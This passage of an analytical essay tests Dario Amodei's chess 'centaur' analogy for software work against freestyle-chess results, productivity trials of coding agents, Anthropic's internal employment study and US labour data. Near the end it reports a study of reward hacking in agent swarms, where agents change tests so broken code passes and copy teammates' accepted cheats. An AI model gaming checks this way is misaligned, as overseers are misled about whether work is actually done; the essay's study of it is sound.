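The Freestyle Battle of 2014 gives a more direct measurement. Thirty entrants played each other over two months, and in each round they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. In the first 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs played lone engines 96 times. The centaurs won 24 games, lost 13 and drew 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

The centaurs were a little lucky to have White, the side that moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. By Nickel's figures, they scored about 65 per cent with White but only about 44 per cent with Black. With equal numbers of each colour, that comes to roughly 54 per cent, a small lead worth about 30 rating points. Chance could account for it over so few games. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' lead came mainly from the opening, and almost vanished when they gained no advantage there.

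The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, a private program on very powerful hardware, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. Their whole lead came from games against the other engines. Most of these teams didn't have Cryptic or its hardware, so the Cryptic games don't quite test synergy. But they are a fair test of Amodei's phrase "any A.I. system alone", and on this evidence the centaurs no longer beat every engine on average.

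A centaur team, Anson Williams and his helpers, still won the Freestyle Battle in 2014. They scored 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alcala, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In the Ultimate Challenge three years later, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. This appears to be the first clear case on record of a lone engine winning a major freestyle tournament.

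One result on unequal hardware can't prove that humans could no longer help. Kasparov said in 2017 that he was still confident that a centaur with the right operator would beat the best computers. But by then it was getting hard to say what the operator would do. In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen had emphasized freestyle chess as a model of how people would work with machines. In 2024 he noted that programs now choose between engines, which had been one of the humans' main jobs. The trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation did the same job for Maia and Leela.

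### When nearly every game is a draw

Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation lets them use engines. If humans still add anything to the engines' play, it should show up here, because this is where they have the most time to think.

Most top-level correspondence games end in draws. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, put the share at between 80 and 90 per cent in the top tournaments. A later forum discussion, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, gives a figure above 95 per cent among the strongest players, in a sample of more than 14,000 games. (NNUE is a kind of small neural network that made engines much better at judging positions.) In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the winner of the 32nd world championship writes that it had been possible to overcome the available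 hardware and software just two years before, but that winning has since become very difficult.

This is probably because chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) illustrates this with human world championships. Three quarters of the games in the 1886 match had a winner, but fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches did. The share fell because modern players make far fewer mistakes, and engines with days to calculate make even fewer.

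This makes a small human contribution very hard to detect. Suppose centaurs win three out of every five decisive games against lone engines. If 62 per cent of all games are draws, as in the centaur-engine games of 2014, the centaurs score 53.8 per cent, and it takes about 260 games to be reasonably confident that their lead isn't luck. If 95 per cent are draws, they score 50.5 per cent, and it takes about 2,000 games.

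Correspondence events are also a flawed test because they don't officially include lone engines. A player who copies an engine's moves looks the same in the results table as one who works for days on each position. The few decisive games might come from human insight, better hardware or a slip by the loser. Organisers have tried to produce decisive results again by changing the scoring. Nickel proposed that not every draw should count as half a point, and that a player who stalemates the opponent should get more. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a tournament set up to try such a system. These schemes might reveal skill that the normal score hides.

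Until then, the draws could mean either that the humans add nothing or that they find better moves but the opponent can still draw. The distinction matters little in ordinary scoring, because a better move that never changes a result creates no synergy.

### Fifteen or twenty years?

The evidence best supports a lead of nine years, from 2005, when centaurs first beat lone engines in a large open tournament, to 2014, when a centaur team last won a major one in these records. The end could reasonably be put as late as 2017, when a lone engine finished first, which would make the lead twelve years. No freestyle event from 2009 to 2013 offers a comparable measurement, and the lead may have been intermittent during that time.

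The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), gives a similar estimate, saying sceptically that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade". Branwen thought it would have been even shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue, or if the centaur tournaments had kept running.

Amodei's figure of 15 or 20 years requires counting from León in 1998. From then to 2017 is 19 years, and including the early part of that period is plausible because grandmasters and engines were then close enough in strength to help each other a good deal. A defensible range is therefore nine to 19 years, with the lower half much better supported. Amodei's figure is at the top of that range, and his "just recently" is off by most of a decade, since even the latest of these dates is nine years before the interview.

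Amodei's figure and his description of the centaur phase fit different periods. The figure reaches 15 years only if it includes the León period, when the engine mostly checked the grandmaster's play. Amodei expects people in software to improve on the output of a clearly stronger machine, and the documented period in which humans did this in chess lasted about a decade.

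## Whether engineers and coding agents now outperform either alone

Amodei's second premise is that an engineer with a coding agent does better than the same engineer without one, and also better than the agent without the engineer. Plenty of research bears on the first claim, which by late 2026 is probably true, though the increase in finished work looks much smaller than the increase in code written. Almost nobody has tested the second claim, even though software is in a centaur phase only if that claim is true.

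### An engineer with and without AI

The best-known trial found that AI made engineers slower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran it from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting big jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers typically worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in model.

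In a trial, developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 per cent.

The study randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, so the result can't come from better or keener developers choosing to use it. But 16 people is a small sample, and the plausible increase in task time ranged from 2 to 39 per cent. These developers also knew their projects so well that a model from early 2025 could add little to their knowledge. The result is now out of date as a measure of speed, but it still gives a good reason to distrust surveys in which engineers say that AI makes them faster, since the developers in this study were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

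METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, twelve days after Amodei's interview came out, METR (2026) reported that the new data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect on productivity. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both uncertainty ranges extended to a 9 per cent slowdown.

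The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20 per cent, but the trial would measure no saving if the developer held back those four. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It had also cut participants' pay, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

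The refusals show that developers value these tools a great deal, but they don't establish that the tools make developers faster. People may hate giving up a tool because it makes work more pleasant, and the first trial's developers would have given speed as their reason even though they were working more slowly.

An earlier and much larger randomised trial, summarised in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), found an average gain of 26 per cent across 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The trial conflicts less with METR's first result than the headline findings suggest, because METR had recruited senior developers who knew their code.

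Later evidence covers agents that can work for long stretches, but most of it isn't randomised. At Microsoft in early 2026, engineers who took up command-line coding agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which are merged when accepted), according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so some of the difference may be due to who they were or what they were working on.

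Teams can merge more code without finishing more work. Fiona Chen and James Stratton followed 718 firms for a Harvard paper described in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30 per cent more lines of code but didn't resolve significantly more of the items on their task lists. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that a single senior colleague had to approve every change on the project, and looked at the junior's work about once a week. An agent can't do much for a team like that until the approval process changes.

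Faros AI collects data from software teams, and by May 2026 its panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the gains for individual developers in this panel had lasted, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster.

A randomised trial outside software found something similar. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code. Six months later, this group had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't put out more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers.

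Epoch AI, a research group, studied some of the most intensive users of AI, 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the days on which somebody contributed included more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2 per cent a year before. No engineer could have done that much alone in a day. Epoch AI calls the estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently.

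This evidence makes it likely that most engineers now get more done with an agent than without one. The gain is large when measured by code written, smaller when measured by changes accepted, and hard to find in the one large dataset that counts completed tasks.

### What Anthropic found among its own staff

Anthropic, where Amodei sees these tools at work, has published the most detailed account of a workplace built around them, a study of its own employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output measures, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. It includes totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

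| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours for each employee hour | 6, in August 2026 | Sessions that employees direct, against a 40-hour week for each employee |
| Commits per engineer | 5.1 times the level of December 2025 | Saved batches of code changes, from a smoothed curve |
| Time spent waiting for a human | About 80% | Elapsed time in sessions that employees direct |
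| Managing agents | 10%, rising to 22% | Share of those sessions, judged by a classifier from short summaries |
| Juniors among new technical hires | 27%, falling to 9% | From early 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Juniors among technical staff | 21%, falling to 14% | The same period |

Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary, that agent hours add together the time of all the helper agents that one session starts, but leave out agents that run with no employee directing them. Ten helpers running for an hour therefore count as ten hours, even if nine of them reach a dead end. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. Agent hours measure computer activity, so they don't show that the agents did six employees' work for each employee. When agents running without an employee's direction are included, agents had already passed employees in March, according to 华尔街见闻's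 *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

Commits are an equally rough measure of output. An engineer can save the same work as one large commit or five small ones, so committing more often would raise the count without raising output. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

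The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, to separate the effect of agents from other changes at a company that tripled in size within a year. It dated adoption to the first month in which an engineer ran at least five agent sessions. It then compared each adopter's output before and after that month, and subtracted the change over the same months among people who hadn't adopted agents. This removes fixed differences between people, such as one engineer always being more productive, and anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a product launch. The adopters' code output rose quickly, and the increase was statistically significant.

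As noted in the study, engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. An engineer who moves to a new project with a lot of code to write has a good reason to start using an agent that month, but would have written more code anyway. The comparison can't separate that increase from the agent's effect. It is still much better evidence than the fivefold rise in commits, which includes the effects of every other change at the company.

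To check whether the extra code was worse, the study compared code that agents wrote for an engineer with code the same engineer wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds within 90 days at about the same rate. That is reassuring about quality, but the engineer chose which jobs to give the agent, could correct it along the way, and could discard a bad attempt before saving it, which kept that attempt out of the comparison. So this is another comparison of an engineer using an agent with an engineer working alone. It doesn't show how the agents' code would have fared if nobody had chosen the jobs and discarded bad attempts.

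Deletion is also a less sensitive test when there is more code than anyone can read. The study estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, highlights the 424 hours estimated for engineering and research. Someone who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of that output. Much of it is presumably notes and intermediate steps rather than finished code, but Amodei's picture of a human checking the machine's output can't mean that the human reads all of it.

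Engineers have responded by spending more of their effort on managing agents. The study calls this "meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions for agents, planning their jobs, building dashboards and setting one agent to review another. Meta-work rose from 10 per cent of the sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. Some coverage misreported this as a share of employees' working time, which the study didn't measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, also reports that technical staff who manage nobody spend 16 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

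The fall in juniors' share of technical staff, from 21 to 14 per cent, drew the most attention. Technical staff also shrank from 61 to 56 per cent of the workforce, but the workforce tripled, so by these figures the number of junior technical employees still rose by about 80 per cent. The shift in preference away from junior technical staff still looks real. The junior share barely moved in non-technical departments, and in an April 2026 survey, roughly one machine-learning manager in three and one software manager in five attributed a cut in their own hiring to AI.

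Hochstein reads this as a sign of what agents can and can't yet replace. Junior engineers mostly do well-defined tasks, which managers now trust agents to do. Managers increasingly look for judgement and independence, which they don't yet trust agents to supply. In terms of the checking inequality, a junior repairs fewer of an agent's errors and spoils more of its good work than a senior does, so juniors' help is the first to stop being worth having. If this is right, software's centaur phase could already be ending for some engineers but not others.

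Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays doubts about the study from researchers who spoke to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study takes the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no independent auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to move development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners, and found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck". A third researcher, Morgan Frank, spoke about the wider labour market rather than Anthropic.

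Posada's objection is fair. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks, and large multiples of agent hours and commits tend to appeal to investors. The objection is strongest against those headline figures, which are the most loosely defined, and weaker against the comparison of adopters with non-adopters, where the study states the main weakness. Baker's complaint about the word "bottleneck" is more fundamental because it concerns the human's role.

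### What the waiting measures

How long agents wait for a human depends heavily on how many agents each person runs. If agents spend 80 per cent of a session waiting, a human who always answered instantly would let it finish in a fifth of the time. But that figure doesn't show that the human is the weak part of the team, or that the agents can't manage without people.

Suppose an agent works for three minutes and then asks a question that takes an engineer three minutes to answer. If the engineer has one agent, it waits half the time. If the engineer has five and answers each in turn, each agent works for three minutes of every 15 and waits for the other 12, or 80 per cent of the time. The engineer is just as fast and the answers are just as good, and the five agents together get more done than the one did. A long wait can therefore be a sign of a sensible arrangement. Hochstein notes that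 the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The value of having an engineer answer the agents' requests depends on what the answers change. If the engineer nearly always types "yes, go on", waiting for a reply only slows the work, and the company should let the agents continue without it. If one answer in ten stops an agent from building the wrong thing, the wait may be well worth it. Both kinds of request seem to occur at Anthropic. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with the same urgency, whether they need a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger.

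A company could separate the two by letting a random half of its waiting agents proceed on their own best guess, then comparing their finished work with that of the agents that kept waiting for a human. Anthropic has the logs and enough sessions to do this within days, but no published study seems to have tried it. The 80 per cent figure shows that humans are slow relative to the number of agents they run, but it doesn't show how much the humans add to the work.

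### The agent without the engineer

A proper test of the second claim would give the same programming jobs to engineers alone, agents alone, and engineers with agents, and have judges assess the results without knowing who produced them. No such test of 2026's agents appears to exist, so the evidence below is indirect.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closest to measuring how well agents work alone. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and measures how often judges find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice that of the next-best models in its table. The projects include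 design, architecture and video as well as software, so the score for programming alone could be quite different.

On this measure the professional still did better on almost 59 per cent of the projects, so a human partner could help a great deal. By the checking inequality, someone who repaired half of the agent's failures could spoil up to 71 per cent of its successes before the pair did worse than the agent alone, and that is more than an engineer is likely to spoil. But the index doesn't include pairs, so this is only a calculation, and repairing a failure might mean redoing the whole project. The share of projects on which the professional does better is also falling fast, from nearly all of them a year earlier.

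Coding agents that work alone are particularly hard to judge because most tests of them rely on automated checks, and code can pass those without being fit to use. In August 2025, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from projects in its first trial. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to merge. It lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own, or didn't meet the project's standards. That model is long out of date and current agents would do better, but these kinds of fault still matter because a team can't easily write automatic checks for them.

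*‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the software vendor DesignVerse that unmanaged agents working in old company systems used the firm's existing code less than 60 per cent of the time. An agent that writes a new date-picker when the company already has one may produce something that works, but the company then has two to maintain, and a later fix to one won't reach the other. An engineer who knows the system would probably catch the duplication. However, DesignVerse has a commercial reason to find this problem, and it didn't measure how often engineers working with agents avoid it.

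Chen and Stratton's data on reviewers are the best hint that engineers improve on what agents produce. After firms adopted agents, reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes to each pull request, even though pull requests had not grown in length. Pipeline Mag takes this to mean that the drafts were worse. If the reviewers were usually right, they were adding a lot, because merging the drafts unchanged would have let many more faults through. But some firms may instead have tightened their approval rules after outages, making reviewers stricter about code of the same quality. The study can't rule that out, and it doesn't show what would have happened to the code without the requested changes.

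Companies' behaviour suggests that they still think review is worth paying for. *Vibe Coding* cites Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's statement that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. At the payments company Stripe, agents write every line of over 1,300 pull requests merged each week. That figure covers only who wrote the code, so a person may still have read it before it was merged. A payments company may also keep reviewers just so that someone is accountable for each change.

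Claude writes about 90 per cent of Claude Code's code, and the Anthropic team behind the product says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which is only possible if software does most of the reviewing. An engineer on such a team contributes mainly by deciding what to build and which warnings to take seriously. That can be valuable, but it is very different from the role of the human in Amodei's chess example, who checked the machine's moves one at a time.

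Some evidence suggests that human review is getting lighter. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active, so the agents' arrival doesn't explain the change. The developers who worked with agents also tested their code a little more thoroughly than before. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who looks less closely will fix fewer errors, and the pair's advantage over the agent alone will shrink even if the agent doesn't improve.

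A second agent can replace the human reviewer only if it doesn't share the first agent's faults. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) suggests that agents can pick up one such fault from each other. Reward hacking means getting a task marked as done by cheating, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

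This makes agents' errors much more dangerous in a team than you would expect from their individual error rates. Two reviewers who each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but may miss nearly one in ten if the second has picked up the first one's habits. A human who hasn't been watching the agents cheat is a more independent check, so could be worth having even when a single agent is more accurate. A separate agent that never sees the others' work might do the same job more cheaply, so Vaid's result supports adding an independent check more directly than adding a human.

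Rejecting a cheat also gave little protection in Vaid's experiments, because agents that had seen the cheat copied it anyway. An engineer who rejects a bad pull request keeps that code out of the product but may not stop the next agent from trying the same trick. To stop it from spreading, the engineer would have to find the cheat before other agents see it, which is hard for someone who can read less than a tenth of what the agents write.

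## Whether demand for software engineers rises in the meantime

If a tool lets one engineer do the work of two, a company may need fewer engineers or more, depending on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

Suppose AI halves the labour that goes into each unit of software, and the price halves too. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, customers buy 2ᵉ times as much. Each unit takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2ᵉ ÷ 2. With an elasticity of 1.5, output rises to 2.83 times its old level and employment rises by 41 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to only 1.41 times and employment falls by 29 per cent. At exactly 1, output doubles and employment stays the same.

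The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the price of software falls in proportion to the cost of engineers' labour. The price also covers servers, sales staff, profit and now fees for the AI. If engineers' labour makes up half the price and the rest stays the same, halving that labour cost cuts the price by only a quarter.

| Elasticity | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by a quarter |
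|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% |
| 1.0 | no change | −33% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% |
| 2.5 | +183% | +3% |

In the last column, engineers gain only if the elasticity is above about 2.4. The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant. A company will probably automate its most tedious paperwork first and gain less from each later program, although people may also find new uses for cheap software.

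### What the toolmakers expect

Amodei has given a reason why demand might rise, though not to Douthat. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company* quotes him as saying that when Claude writes 90 per cent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and possibly more. He said they can concentrate on the other 10 per cent, editing, writing the hardest parts and supervising a group of models, and end up "10 times more productive".

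If every engineer produces ten times as much, demand for software must also grow tenfold for all of them to keep their jobs. If the price of software falls to a tenth, the number of engineers more than triples with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, but falls by about two thirds with an elasticity of 0.5. A larger productivity gain makes either change larger.

Tenfold is also too high an estimate for most engineers, because writing code is only part of the job. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, said in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that typing code used to take perhaps half of his day. Handing all of it to an agent would free that half and at most double what he can do.

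Other executives have predicted more hiring. In 2025, Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, said that the smartest companies would hire more developers, and Mike Cannon-Brookes of the software company Atlassian expected to employ more engineers in five years. Both companies charge per user, so they have a commercial interest in there being more developers.

Cherny makes the most extreme forecast. In February 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported his view that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of the year and that "builder" would replace it. He later told Platformer that there will be 100 times more engineers than today if the word covers everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. He expects some companies to need fewer engineers, because each engineer does more, and others to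 need many more, because they can take on more projects.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts 1.72 million software developers in the United States in 2025. A hundred times that is 172 million, slightly more than the 170.3 million total jobs in the same agency's *Employment Projections* (2026). Cherny didn't limit his forecast to one country, but at that scale he must mostly be counting people who build software as part of another job, such as an accountant who has an agent write a program to check invoices. His forecast could come true while the number of professional software engineers falls, so it lends little support to Amodei's.

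### Openings, jobs and pay

The figures for late 2026 are mixed.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US software job postings on Indeed | up almost 15% | February 2025 to mid-2026 |
| All US job postings on Indeed | down 7% | same period |
| Engineering openings at tech companies worldwide | up 2.5% | past year, as of November 2026 |
| Software engineers hired in the US | 113,000, against a peak of 239,000 in 2022 | year to April 2026 |
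| Number of US software developers | up 1.5% | 2023 to 2025 |
| Number of US computer programmers | down 16% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Median pay of US software developers | up 2.2% | May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Median pay in all US occupations | up 3.0% | 2024 to 2025 |

The first two rows come from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, which starts its comparison at the launch of Claude Code. Even after the rise, software postings were 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall were roughly back to theirs. Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026.

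By November, the recovery had stalled at technology companies. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, tracked openings at more than 9,000 of them and found that engineering openings had grown by 29 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, but by only 2.5 per cent in the past year. There were fewer engineering openings than in March. This figure may differ from Indeed's partly because Indeed's data stop in the summer. Growth may also have moved to banks, manufacturers and other employers outside the technology industry.

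Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen by 44 per cent while hires have fallen by 17 per cent. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers have become harder to find, which is possible, especially for senior roles. But a count of openings also rises when each one stays open longer. A company that fills 100 jobs a month has about 100 openings at any time if each takes a month to fill, and 200 if each takes two months, without hiring anyone extra. (The openings are also worldwide, and the hires are only in the US.)

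Hires are an imperfect measure of demand too. In 2022, many engineers changed jobs, and each move counted as a hire without changing the number of engineers employed. If engineers now stay in their jobs, hiring can halve without any fall in employment.

The official count of developers is close to flat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) put it at 1,692,100 in 2023, so the profession had added only about 26,000 jobs by 2025. The bureau's fuller survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), leaves out the self-employed and found 1,687,890 developers in May 2025. Its estimates are slow to show changes because they pool employers' answers from three years. The May 2025 estimates still include some answers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

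Computer programmers have done much worse. Fortune (2025) explains that programmers, in the official sense, mostly write code that others have specified, while developers design software and have a much wider range of duties. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 92,230 programmers in May 2025, down from 109,870 in 2024, a figure that the careers page *Computer Programmers* republishes from official data. One would expect this pattern if AI were taking over the coding and leaving the rest of the job.

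Programming employment was shrinking long before AI, though. *Employed full time*, a household-survey series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows the number of full-time programmers falling from 689,000 in 2000 to 425,000 in 2019. It also shows a rise from 325,000 to 352,000 between 2024 and 2025, when the employers' survey showed a steep fall. The two surveys also differ on the size of the occupation, presumably because many people call themselves programmers while their employers call them developers. Some of the long decline may therefore be a change of job title, and I would not read much into any single year of either series.

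Pay gives little sign of a shortage. Developers' median pay rose from $133,080 in May 2024, according to Career Girls' *Software Developer*, to $135,980 a year later. That was a smaller percentage rise than in median pay for all workers. Advertised pay for software jobs was growing at a similar rate, 2.1 per cent a year, in December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If companies were competing hard for scarce engineers, pay should have been rising faster.

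Official forecasts have become less optimistic. The Bureau first projected that the number of developers would grow by 17.9 per cent over ten years, then 15.8 per cent, and now 10 per cent. It expects the number of programmers to fall by 7.3 per cent, according to figures republished by Wagedex. However, the Bureau's *Employment Projections* assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and acknowledges that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. The forecasts therefore can't be used to predict what happens if Amodei is right about AI.

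### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

Much of the fall in software hiring after 2022 probably had nothing to do with AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time online and borrowing was cheap. Interest rates then rose steeply, which hurts businesses that spend on engineers now in the hope of profits years later. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT came out, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

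The wider economy is still weak. In November 2026 the US lost 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) says employers are worried about high interest rates and inflation. So AI could be adding some demand for engineers even if the number of openings is flat.

The rebound in postings began at about the time coding agents arrived. Indeed's Hiring Lab calls the timing a coincidence "that cannot be ignored", but warns that it doesn't prove the agents caused the rebound. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the increase, and according to Fortune (2026), more than 47 per cent of software postings in April mentioned AI somewhere.

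But companies could be hiring these people for two different reasons. One is that agents make each engineer more productive, so more projects are worth doing, as in the elasticity example. The other is that companies are spending huge sums on building AI products and fitting them into their businesses, and need engineers to do it. That demand would exist even if agents didn't help engineers at all, and it could disappear if the spending stopped. We can't tell from the postings how much of the hiring is due to each.

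### Young developers

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment among programmers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up or grown.

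A struggling company might cut young staff of every kind, so the researchers also compared young workers in the most and least AI-exposed jobs at the same firms. Employment in the most exposed group had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed group, and an update that November put the figure at 16 per cent. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and young workers did much better where people mostly use it as an assistant. This roughly fits the idea that jobs are safer where the human still adds something.

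According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index also reports that employment has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024 among developers aged 22 to 25, and by 16 per cent among young workers in exposed fields generally. These figures are so close to the payroll study's that they may well come from the same data with a different starting date, in which case adding the two falls together would count the same lost jobs twice.

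Companies can end up employing fewer young developers without laying anyone off. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites research finding that AI reduces employment through "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Dismissing experienced employees costs money and loses their knowledge of the company's systems, but a company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave.

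Slower hiring shrinks this age group especially sharply because people soon age out of it. A firm that hires ten 22-year-olds a year and has ten developers of each age from 22 to 25 has 40 in the group. If it instead hires an average of 7.5 a year for three years, it will have 32.5, a fall of 19 per cent. So cutting yearly hiring by a quarter is enough to produce a fall like the one in the payroll data. A cut of that size is serious for the graduates who aren't hired, but it is much smaller than a collapse in entry-level hiring.

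The cause is still in dispute because the same arithmetic applies whatever the reason for the cut. A firm that hired too many developers in 2021 and then stopped would show the same pattern. Comparing jobs within a firm accounts for a general hiring freeze, but not for a freeze on software jobs in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results without technology firms and without computer jobs. This strengthens the case that AI is hurting young workers in general, but it can't show how much of the fall among developers is due to AI.

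The timing also fits poorly with AI as the only cause. The fall began in late 2022 or soon after, when AI models could write snippets of code but not yet finish a junior engineer's assignment. My guess is that the end of the pandemic boom started the fall and AI has since prolonged it. The recent rebound in senior postings supports a role for AI, because cheaper borrowing or a better market should have helped juniors as well. So does Anthropic's shift away from junior engineers while it was growing fast.

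### Three layoffs and a checkbox

In the first half of 2026, Block, Snap and Intuit announced large layoffs that the press linked to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, looked into each one.

Block, which makes Cash App, announced 4,000 job cuts in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made "smaller and flatter teams" possible, and pointed to the improvement in models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone for very limited gains.

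Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65 per cent of new code. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and Snap had lost money in every full year since its shares began trading in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in various roles in its augmented-reality division, whereas cuts caused by coding agents should fall on programmers across the company.

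Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and reporters linked the cuts to the deals. But its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management.

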